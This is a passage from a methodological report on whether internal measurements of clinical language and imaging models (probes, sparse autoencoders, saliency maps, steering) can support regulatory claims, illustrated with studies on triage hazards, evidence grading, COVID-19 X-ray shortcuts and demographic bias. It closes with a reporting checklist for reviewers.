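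He also took pairs of claims with different grades and measured how often each method ranked the better-supported claim higher. The probes scored more than 8 percentage points below the word counts, whether or not the two claims used similar words. After he removed what the word counts could predict, the rank correlation between probe score and true grade fell to 0.114 and was not significant in any model.

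The probes scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier that used the claim's length, its hedging words and the rarity of its vocabulary, so they picked up more than the crudest features of the text. But they still relied mostly on vocabulary. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the best probe (75.7), while a model from the same family with 14 billion gave 70.4. If the probes were detecting an understanding of evidence, the larger model would probably have done better. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models' representations stay closer to the surface of the text, which makes them easier for a simple probe to read.

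The baseline must be strong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found many settings in which probes built on sparse autoencoders had seemed helpful but no longer did when compared with better baselines. For a triage alarm, a search for "chest pain" would be too easy to beat, so the developer should train a good text classifier on the same messages. For medical images, the equivalent baseline uses only the scanner, the hospital and the patient's age.

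### New sources and topics

When cases come from several sources, a probe can score very well by detecting the source instead of the property it is meant to measure, which is called a source confound. In Tayebi Arasteh's data, almost all the claims graded very low came from Trialstreamer, and none of those graded high did. A probe could therefore separate "high" from the rest by detecting how Trialstreamer claims are written. A random split doesn't expose this, because it puts claims from every source in both the training and test sets.

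One check is to fit and test the probe within a single source, which lowered the median AUROC to 59.9. The other is to leave a whole group out of training and test on it. When the group was a clinical topic, the median was 58.0, and results ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the perfect score to topics whose claims came from one source with one pattern of grades. When the group was a grading scheme, the median was 52.0, no better than the 53.1 he got from shuffled labels in the same test.

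Differences between scanners cause the same problem in medical imaging. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUROC on images from another. The study measured the models' outputs, but a probe on the same models would be subject to the same change in images.

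The developer of the triage alarm could fit the probe on messages from 11 of the 12 practices, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until it has been tested on every practice. The probe's result at the practice where it performs worst matters more than its average result, because the alarm will be used for patients there too.

### Which claims about evidence strength survive

Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to grade the claims themselves. When shown no examples, 16 of the 22 models gave usable answers, with a median accuracy of 22.2%, against 47.1% for the probes. He compares both with the 25% expected from guessing among four grades. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had a grade of "low", so a model that always answered "low" would score 48.5%, higher than the probes' median. The study would have excluded that model, because it left out models that gave the same grade in more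 than 80% of their answers.

Rank correlation is a fairer measure here, because giving the same answer every time earns no credit. The median was 0.342 for the probes and −0.034 for the written grades, so the written grades were uninformative. But the comparison favoured the probes, which learned from 14,425 graded claims, while the prompts included at most eight examples. The Trialstreamer grades also depended on how well researchers had run each trial, which the claims don't describe because they report only the findings. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that better prompts or some extra training might narrow the gap.

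A probe may also measure a property that is only correlated with the intended one. In the full set of claims, the direction that the probes used for evidence strength also predicted whether a claim was true, with an AUROC of 84.2. This fell to 50.4 on a set balanced so that evidence grade and truth were unrelated. Tayebi Arasteh takes this as a sign that models represent the two separately, but the balanced set is weak evidence for that because nearly all its low-grade claims came from one source and its high-grade claims from others. The direction may therefore have separated sources rather than grades.

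| Claim | Result | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict the grade of similar claims | 71.8, against 44.8 with shuffled labels | Yes, in all 22 models |
| They reflect more than length, hedging and rare words | 11.3 points better than those features | Yes |
| They add something to the words | 78.9 for words alone, lower with activations added | No |
| The probes work on new clinical topics | 58.0, ranging from 38.7 to 100 | Not reliably |
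| The probes work under another grading scheme | 52.0, against 53.1 with shuffled labels | No |
| Models don't state the grade when asked | Rank correlation of −0.034 | Yes, for the prompts tested |
| Models represent strength separately from truth | 50.4 on the balanced set | Unclear |
| A probe can flag weakly supported claims | AUROC of 69.2 | Yes, on similar claims |

The flag for weak claims is the most practical result, and using it requires no theory about what the model understands, but its value is modest. About 73% of the test claims were weak, so flagging every claim would be right more often than the median probe, which was right 70.6% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh notes that a simple text classifier flags weak claims about as well.

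### Randomised weights

A probe can also succeed on a model that has learned nothing. If a researcher replaces a model's trained weights with random numbers, the activations still depend on the input words, so a probe can learn to extract information about those words. Comparing probe scores on the trained model and on copies with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the model's training.

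*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher fits the same kind of probe on B random copies and counts how many do at least as well as the probe on the trained model. The p-value is

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random copies match the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches.

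The paper applies the test to BERT, a language model from 2018, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes for whether a review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes read the locations of places from their names. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on random models, although much of the information was already present before the first layer.

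Failing the test means that training added nothing the probe could detect, though the information may still be present. Suppose the triage probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on the trained model and 0.94 on copies with random weights. The alarm might still be useful, but the developer couldn't cite 0.98 as evidence that the model had learned to recognise emergencies. Tayebi Arasteh's main controls don't include random weights, although his word-count baseline makes it likely that random copies would score well too.

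Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. A language model described what each entry responded to, and a standard score measured how well the description predicted when the entry was active. In many settings, especially for larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random models. The entries still differed, since those from random models tended to respond to a single word or part of a word. An entry labelled "chest pain" may therefore respond only to the word "chest". Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random models, along with measures of how abstract the entries are.

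### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. They replaced the classifiers' weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps each time. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when nothing the model had learned was left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

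Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on shuffled labels. If a map for a CT scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. With a method called integrated gradients, a bird's outline stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, even though the map's correlation with the original fell to zero when the researchers accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the answer.

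In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. They checked whether each method located abnormalities accurately, gave repeatable results, and changed its output when the model's weights were randomized. Every method failed at least one of these tests. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues found that heat maps were less accurate than radiologists' own markings on chest X-rays.

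*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the 2018 check depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object, any reasonable map will highlight it, so maps from trained and random models look alike. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed the check as well as plain gradients did. Failing the check is therefore weaker grounds for rejecting a method than it first seemed. Passing doesn't show that a map is correct either, since nobody knows what the correct map would be.

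Research since then hasn't produced a method that resolves this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2024 proof that no attribution method can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. It also cites experiments in which tiny changes to an image altered the map but not the prediction. Borra and colleagues still want explanations to help doctors notice when a model relies on an artefact. A developer who offers maps for that purpose can test them by adding a known artefact to the training images, confirming that the model uses it, and checking whether the maps highlight it.

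### Changes that should not matter

A measurement of what a model does should stay the same when someone rewrites the model without changing what it does. This property is called invariance, and many simple measurements lack it.

The toy network from the start of this report shows the problem. Its unit 2 computes −pain + days + 1, and the output is 2 × unit 1 − unit 2. Suppose we multiply unit 2's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The two changes cancel because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c.

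| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | −pain + days + 1 | −10 × pain + 10 × days + 10 |
| Outgoing weight of unit 2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Output for patient A | 2 | 2 |
| Output for patient B | −1 | −1 |
| Unit 2's activation for patient B | 1 | 10 |
| Weight norm | 3.46 | 14.46 |

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is four times as large, but every patient gets the same answer. A change in the norm is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an update has made the model riskier. The activations also changed, so the earlier toy probe, with weights 1 and −1, would now score patient B at −10 instead of −1 and would need a new fit and cut-off. CKA, the measure that Mielcarz and colleagues used on brain scans, does not change when the neurons are reordered or all rescaled by the same factor, but it can change when a single neuron is rescaled.

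*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposes a comparison meant to ignore such changes. The method first divides each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the norm of those weights, and multiplies its outgoing weights by that norm. In both versions of the toy network, unit 2 then becomes −0.71 × pain + 0.71 × days + 0.71, with an outgoing weight of −1.41.

That removes the scaling but not the order of the neurons, which is also arbitrary. Ten neurons in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing the output. Kutomanov therefore compares neurons by the inputs that activate them. He runs a sample of inputs through both networks and lists the inputs for which each neuron is above zero. He then calculates the Jaccard distance between the lists of two neurons, one from each network, which is the share of inputs on either list that are not on both.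 An algorithm pairs the neurons of the two layers so that the total distance is as small as possible.

The method works only for networks with the same architecture, and the result depends on the sample of inputs. It also ignores how strongly a neuron responds, so two neurons that switch on for the same patients count as identical even if one reacts far more to severe cases. Its scaling step relies on a property of ReLU that the activation functions in most current language models lack. For now, a developer comparing two versions of a triage model would do better to test the measurement by reordering or rescaling neurons in ways that don't change the output, then checking that the reported number stays the same.

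### When several explanations fit

A measurement can be repeatable and still support more than one account of how the model works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output is still right when B is switched off, so A seems to explain the behaviour, but B seems to explain it equally well when A is switched off instead. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because both are equally simple.

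A different experiment can settle this case. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1. If only B mattered, the output would be 0, so that account is wrong. The same experiment on B rules out the account in which only A matters. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the candidate accounts.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. It found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that several algorithms fitted the same network. Mahale's conflicting statements about early and late layers may be an example of this in a larger model. But Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable results don't prove that several explanations are equally good, because small samples and rough approximations also cause instability. According to *High-Dimensional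 Statistics*, researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an explanation is complete, minimal or likely to hold in new cases.

How much a rival explanation of the model's behavior matters depends on the claim. An alarm has to predict missed emergencies, and it can do that whichever explanation is right. But if a developer tells a regulator that the model "decides on the basis of symptoms, not insurance status", a rival explanation that fits the evidence equally well is a serious objection. The developer should then report every explanation consistent with the evidence, or drop the claim about how the model decides.

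### Replication by someone else

Peer review doesn't reliably catch these problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. An outside team that repeats a measurement before a regulator relies on it is more likely to find such differences, particularly if it chooses some of the settings itself.

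The outside team needs different access for different tests.

| Test | What the outside team needs |
|---|---|
| Baseline that sees only the words | The labelled cases |
| Resampling, shuffled labels, held-out sources | The labelled cases, their sources, and the saved activations |
| New cases | A way to submit cases to the product and receive activations |
| Randomised weights | The architecture, and permission to run it with other weights |
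| Reordering or rescaling neurons | The model's weights |

The team can do many of the checks with saved activations, but it can't tell whether they came from the version on sale, so it should submit at least some cases of its own. For a closed model, the company that trained it could run the tests under supervision, and FDA's proposed master files could hold the results.

Tayebi Arasteh's study would be fairly easy to replicate because he used only open models and public sources, and he published his code. Copyright prevented him from sharing the claims, so another team would have to rebuild the collection. The team would also need at least two large graphics processors for the biggest models. He did not test closed models, which many commercial products use.

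### A minimum reporting list

A reviewer should expect a file that relies on an internal measurement to include at least the following:

- the property, product version, population, decision and threshold in the claim
- the layer, token, type of probe and cut-off, and how many alternatives the developer tried before choosing them
- the number of cases from each source with each label, who labelled them, and how the developer divided them between training and testing
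- the result with a confidence interval, the spread over at least 100 refits on resampled cases, and the number of cases that changed sides
- the share of other defensible settings that lead to the same conclusion
- the result with shuffled labels, after repeating the whole procedure
- the result of the best available classifier that uses only the text, or only the scanner, site and patient details, and any gain from adding the internal measurement to it
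- the result of always giving the most common answer, wherever the file reports accuracy
- separate results for each held-out site, source and topic, including the worst
- the result on randomised copies of the model, with the number of copies and the p-value
- for any comparison between models or versions, a check that the number stays the same when neurons are reordered or rescaled without changing the output
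- any other explanation of the model's behaviour that fits the evidence equally well
- who repeated the measurement, what access they had, and whether they used their own cases
- any test on this list that the developer did not run, and why

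## Checking that the measurement tracks what the model does

A probe can give repeatable results, outperform a word-count baseline and work at a new hospital, yet still measure something that has no effect on the product's replies. A developer therefore has to check the probe's behavioural validity separately. Testing whether the probe predicts the replies requires only the activations and replies from new cases. To test whether changing what the probe measures also changes the replies, someone has to alter the activations while the model runs and compare the result with that of a random change of equal size.

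### Predicting the output on new cases

Developers can easily test a prediction against the wrong target. A triage probe usually learns from physicians' labels, so a high AUROC shows that it agrees with physicians about which messages describe emergencies. An alarm based on the probe has to predict which emergencies the assistant will answer badly. Suppose the probe gives high scores to 95 of 100 emergencies, and the assistant misses only the other five. The probe's AUROC could be high even though the alarm would catch none of the assistant's misses.

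Activations also have to add information that the outputs don't already provide. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tried to predict which cybersecurity questions two small open models would get wrong. They first built a strong predictor from the question, the answer, the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding activations raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when the models had to recall catalogue codes, and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Yet activations alone predicted errors better on the recall task than on the multiple-choice questions. On the recall task, the code a model wrote was already enough to identify most wrong answers. This overlap would not be visible in a file that reported only the AUROC for activations alone.

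### Comparing a change with a random one

A large enough push in almost any direction will change some outputs. In the toy network, adding (1, −1) to patient B's activations changed the case from routine to urgent, but about 40% of all vectors of the same length would have done the same. The change therefore doesn't prove that this direction carries urgency.

In a language model with thousands of activations per token, a random direction rarely lines up with anything the model uses, so it is a fairly lenient control. A stricter control is a direction computed from shuffled labels and scaled to the same size as the original. Whichever control they use, researchers should count the correct answers that the change spoiled as well as the errors it fixed.

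### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu and colleagues tested whether steering could use the information a probe detects to improve a model's replies. In their triage study, the probe on Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.982, but Qwen flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) in its replies. The other model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can read and overwrite. It flagged 51 of the hazards (35%).

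The researchers tried four methods:

- Concept steering overwrites the 20 Steerling concepts most associated with each kind of hazard.
- Sparse autoencoder steering sets the 20 entries most associated with hazards to their average level in the hazards that Qwen had flagged.
- Activation patching takes Qwen's average activations for flagged hazards, subtracts the average for missed ones, and adds the difference at layer 22.
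- The "truthfulness separator vector" uses the same formula at layer 23.

The table gives the errors each method corrected and the correct detections it disrupted. The Steerling counts cover only the cases a physician wrote for the study.

| Method | Misses corrected | Detections disrupted | Net | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 | 26 corrected, 29 disrupted |
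| Concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 | None reported |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 | 0 corrected, 0 disrupted |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 | None reported |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 | None reported |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 | 7 corrected, 7 disrupted |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 | Not completed |

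In the concept steering test, switching off hazard concepts corrected fewer missed hazards than switching off random concepts, which served as the control. Switching off hazard concepts would not be expected to help a model notice hazards in the first place. In Steerling, 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the output. A vendor could truthfully advertise a model with 33,732 readable concepts even if the model's replies hardly depended on them.

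The sparse autoencoder result is harder to interpret, because intervening on either the chosen entries or random ones changed nothing, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the change may also have been too weak, or the autoencoder too poor. They trained it on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 entries. Increasing the strength until some replies changed would at least have shown that the intervention could affect the output.

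Patching and the separator vector, which are nearly the same method, did best. At strength 5, the separator vector had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6. This is the study's best evidence that the direction matters. At strength 10, the separator vector would raise Qwen's sensitivity from 45% to 56%, but the researchers ran out of computing time before finishing the random control at that strength.

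Even with a finished control, there would be three reasons to doubt the gain of 15 cases. First, Basu and colleagues computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so its effect on new hazards is unknown. Second, the comparison leaves out the 256 harmless cases. If steering made Qwen sound more urgent about everything, it would correct many misses and disrupt few detections, but the comparison would not include the added false alarms. Third, Qwen's baseline replies were sampled randomly, while its steered replies always used the most probable next token. This difference would have changed some replies even without steering, and it may explain many of the changes at strength 1.

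When steering along a probe's direction fails, the model may still use the information, because that direction may be only part of what the model uses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) responds that a gap remains if an accurate estimate is easy to read from the model's internals but the model's choices don't use it. In a game, researchers can check this by comparing the payoff from acting on the estimate with the payoff the model obtained. In triage, they could compare how many hazards the probe and the model's replies each catch at the same false alarm rate.

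### Steering that worked better

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, report more success with a more careful design. They sorted 8,617 hospital discharge notes into 17 broad disease groups by billing code and used sparse autoencoders to compute a direction for each group in 11 open models. To test whether the directions affect a model's choice of disease group, they chose the layer and strength using half of the patients and reported the effect on the other half. Each of their four controls changed one component while keeping the layer, strength and notes the same.

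In a simulated deployment, steering the Qwen models along these directions produced a small gain of 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per 100 cases. In a blinded review, activation strength also predicted which answers clinicians preferred, with 76% agreement where activations differed most. As with the triage probe, the disease groups were almost as easy to read in the earliest layers as in later ones, so vocabulary may explain part of the result. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in the Qwen models a bare diagnosis activated fewer than three of the ten best features on average, while a full note activated all ten.

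The choice of features may matter as much as the controls. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) steers models that write radiology reports, and selects autoencoder features by changing them and scoring the clinical errors in the resulting reports. Basu and colleagues instead chose features that were more active in hazard cases, but a feature can be more active in those cases without affecting the model's reply.

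Researchers can also intervene during training. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) suppresses features linked to artefacts in hospital notes while fine-tuning a model to predict deaths within 30 days, and reports better predictions. Basu and colleagues tested only changes made while the model runs, and suggest that changing the weights might work better.

### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues repeat the 53-point knowledge-action gap in their case against mandatory interpretability. The figure mixes an AUROC with a sensitivity, and each of those numbers also has its own problems.

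The 45% comes from the word search that missed advice in the third person. Qwen probably used that phrasing because the prompt said a care coordinator had shared the message. The refined search found urgent advice for 105 of the 144 hazards, so the same subtraction gives a gap of 25 points. That is 40 more hazards than the first search found, about twice as many as the best steering corrected.

That correction also affects the steering results. Basu and colleagues argue that the faulty search does not bias them, because it applied equally to steered and unsteered replies. But they built the steering direction by comparing "flagged" with "missed" hazards, and about half of the misses were not real. The direction may therefore partly separate two ways of phrasing the same advice, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes in wording only.

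"Hazard" is also a broader category than "emergency". Of the 132 hazards that the physician wrote, 21 concern privacy, 16 concern taking prescriptions as directed, and 10 concern reconciling lists of medicines. A good reply to a privacy question might contain no urgent phrase. But Steerling also missed some emergencies. It flagged both suicide risks and both heart emergencies, but none of the four child overdoses.

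Changing only the answer format can also change the gap between a model's activations and its answers. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* tested three models on 60 cases, once with free-text replies and once with a choice of four letters. Gemma 3 4B was right 17 percentage points more often in free text, while the larger Gemma 3 12B was right 10 points less often. Probes could read the urgency of the case from the activations equally well in both formats.

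### What the source of a case gives away

The probe's AUROC of 0.982 may owe a good deal to a source confound. Hazards make up 132 of the 200 written cases but only 12 of the 200 real messages. A classifier that could tell only where a case came from, and called every written case a hazard, would catch 132 of the 144 hazards. It would also correctly clear 188 of the 256 harmless cases. For a yes-or-no classifier, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

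AUROC = (132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

This classifier uses no medical information. Subtracting Qwen's 45% from its AUROC would still produce a "knowledge-action gap" of 37 points.

Separate results for written cases and real messages would show how much the probe relied on which of the two it was given. The study reports these only for Qwen's replies, not for the probe. Qwen flagged 62 of the 132 written hazards and 22 of the 68 harmless written cases. Among real messages, it flagged 3 of 12 hazards and 18 of 188 harmless ones. Its replies therefore did little to separate hazards from harmless cases in either group.

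If the published AUROC was computed over all 400 cases together, it still limits how poorly the probe could have done within each group. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 660 of them in the wrong order. In 132 × 68 = 8,976 of the pairs, both cases are written. Even if every error fell among those pairs, the AUROC on written cases would be 1 − 660/8,976, or about 0.93, so the source of the cases alone cannot explain the probe's success.

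The limit is much weaker for real messages, which have only 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs. If every error were among these pairs, the AUROC on real messages would be about 0.71. If the overall AUROC were 0.968, the lower end of its confidence interval, the AUROC on real messages could be as low as 0.48, which is no better than guessing. The published figures therefore do not rule out that the probe works well on a physician's vignettes but fails on messages from patients.

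Even good results on the written cases may reflect little more than which words the cases contain. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 at layer 0, the earliest layer it read, and the best later layer added only 0.018. Tayebi Arasteh found that word counts predicted evidence strength better than his probes did, but Basu and colleagues report no word-count baseline.

### What remains of the finding

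Even on the generous reading, Qwen gave no urgent advice for 39 of the 144 hazards, and the probe would probably have flagged some of those. So a gap very likely exists, but we can't tell from the study how large it is.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) finds a similar gap with a different method, comparing models' written reasoning with their final decisions on cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision left it out. The model with the smallest gap, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was simply more willing to commit to an action, often the wrong one, so a small gap does not by itself show that a model is safe.

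In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model moving through a maze described in text. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. A probe could read the situation from the model's activations, but editing those activations gave the researchers little control over the model's next move. Replacing the model's reasoning text with that from another decision gave them much more control.

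These criticisms apply least to Basu and colleagues' suggestion of using the probe as an independent monitor. A monitor doesn't depend on steering or on whether the model uses the information the probe detects. It only has to predict bad replies on new cases better than a text classifier does.

The monitor still has to pass that test on real messages. According to the original search, Qwen missed only nine hazards in those messages. If a probe caught eight of the nine, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate would run from 57% to 98%. The hospital would also need to know how many alarms its staff could handle.

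### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

In an older case, an internal finding led to a convincing behavioural test. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so the source of an X-ray perfectly predicted its label. This is a more extreme version of the problem in the triage data. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the models lost half of their performance.

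Saliency maps suggested why, often highlighting the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and comparing the effect with swapping random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the models' predictions significantly more. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Anyone who could submit images to the models could repeat these experiments without relying on saliency maps.

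Testing on outside data alone could have missed part of the problem, because the models also relied on how the patient was positioned, and that difference in positioning was present in both datasets. A model can keep its accuracy at a new hospital because the same shortcut works there, so there is good reason to examine a model's internals even after it has passed external validation.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If one of these classifiers can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It doesn't require access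 to the product's internals, but it finds only the shortcuts that someone thought to check for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models.

### Demographic bias inside clinical language models

More recent studies look for bias in how language models handle patients' race and gender. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined OLMo 7B, an open model that made 98% of its invented sarcoidosis patients female, although only about 64% of real patients in the United States are. Changing the activations at just one token in layer 18 made every invented patient male. Information about race was more spread out within the model, and they could change patients' race less reliably.

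The researchers then took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Inserting the activations for "female" instead of "male" raised the share of patients judged at risk by 3.5 percentage points. Inserting "Black" instead of "white" raised it by 8.25 points. When the researchers stated the patient's gender or race in the prompt instead, the differences were 3.6 and 4.3 points. This behavioural test confirmed the direction of both biases and matched the size of the gender effect, but the race effect was about half as large as the internal intervention had suggested. A developer should report the figure from the prompts, since patients and doctors will use the model through prompts.

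Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 2 models. They found a feature in each model that responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When they strengthened this feature, the share of patients the model considered at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models' written explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

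These increases show how far the entry can push the models, not how differently the models treat real patients. Ahsan and Wallace chose a strength that favoured "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. To measure the bias, they would have to write the patient's race into the notes and ask the same question about belligerence.

They did run that kind of test on other questions, such as whether a patient was at risk of cocaine abuse or should receive pain relief. Changing only the stated race significantly shifted the models' preference between "yes" and "no" in all five reported combinations of task and model.

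The same entries helped to find a possible bias but were less useful for removing it. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the entry lowered it to 46%. On the more realistic tasks, switching off all the race-related entries had no effect in three of the five combinations and very little in the other two. The instruction did more, reducing the difference between Black and white patients in four of the five.

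In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) started from a failure already visible in the outputs. They asked three models to infer a patient's race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. They then identified neurons associated with race and reversed their effect. Reversing the neurons for explicit racial terms removed the original wrong label from the misclassified cases in all three models, and about 80% of Llama's answers became correct.

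Strong activation was a poor predictor of how much changing a neuron would affect the model's output. In Llama, the neurons for indirect cues to Asian identity were more active than those for explicit terms, yet changing them had less effect. The published results are for misclassified cases, so they don't show how many correct answers the same change would make wrong. Hu and colleagues also did not test whether a model that guesses race badly gives worse medical advice.

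All the models in these bias interventions have nine billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind many commercial assistants.

### When an internal finding earns weight

In all of these studies, a reviewer can give weight to an internal finding when it predicts a failure that a new behavioural test then confirms. The findings about side markers on X-rays and the effect of gender on OLMo's depression assessments meet this standard. The belligerence finding doesn't yet, because nobody has repeated it with race stated in words. The triage probe might meet the standard if someone tested it on new patient messages.

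Suppose the developer of the invented triage assistant finds an autoencoder entry that responds to mentions of Medicaid, and strengthening that entry makes the assistant's advice less urgent. The developer should first write down the prediction that emergency messages mentioning Medicaid will get less urgent advice than the same messages mentioning private insurance. The developer should then test the prediction on, say, 400 new emergency messages, each written in both versions.

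Suppose the advice differs in 32 pairs, and the Medicaid version gets the less urgent advice in 24 of them. If insurance had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. The developer has found a real fault, which a regulator can reproduce without access to the activations. With a split of 17 to 15, the developer should not claim that the assistant treats Medicaid patients differently, though the entry might still be worth watching.

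The developer should report every prediction, including the ones that failed. If 3 of 20 internal findings lead to confirmed faults, a file listing only those 3 would make the method look better than it is. A fair comparison would give clinicians the same amount of time to propose 20 tests of their own.

Behavioural tests can find many faults without internal measurements. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven models 240 cases, first in clean form and then with realistic complications such as emotional language or a changed patient background. All seven did well on the clean cases, but when a patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, GPT-5 reversed 27% of its initially correct judgments, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. To add to these tests, an internal method has to find faults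 they miss or find the same faults sooner.

Under the rule, a developer gets no credit for failing to find a problem. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to search a lending model for race features and found none with a clear racial meaning, but steering the same model showed that racial information did affect its decisions. A developer who reports finding no race feature in a medical model has shown very little, and still has to change the race in the patients' notes and compare the replies.

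## Connecting the measurement to patient outcomes

A probe could predict every bad reply from a triage assistant and still predict patient outcomes poorly, because some patients ignore good advice and others recover despite bad advice. A developer who offers the probe in place of clinical results is using it as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that replaces a patient outcome because people expect it to predict that outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of clinical trials use a surrogate as their main result, depending on the field and the definition.

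Researchers can measure blood pressure in both groups of a trial, but a probe has no activations to read for patients who receive ordinary care without the assistant. A probe can therefore help compare two versions of an assistant, but not care with an assistant to care without one. A developer could also train a model until the probe's readings look good without improving the model's advice.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

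A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, and patients who have many of them are more likely to die. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Doctors reasonably expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

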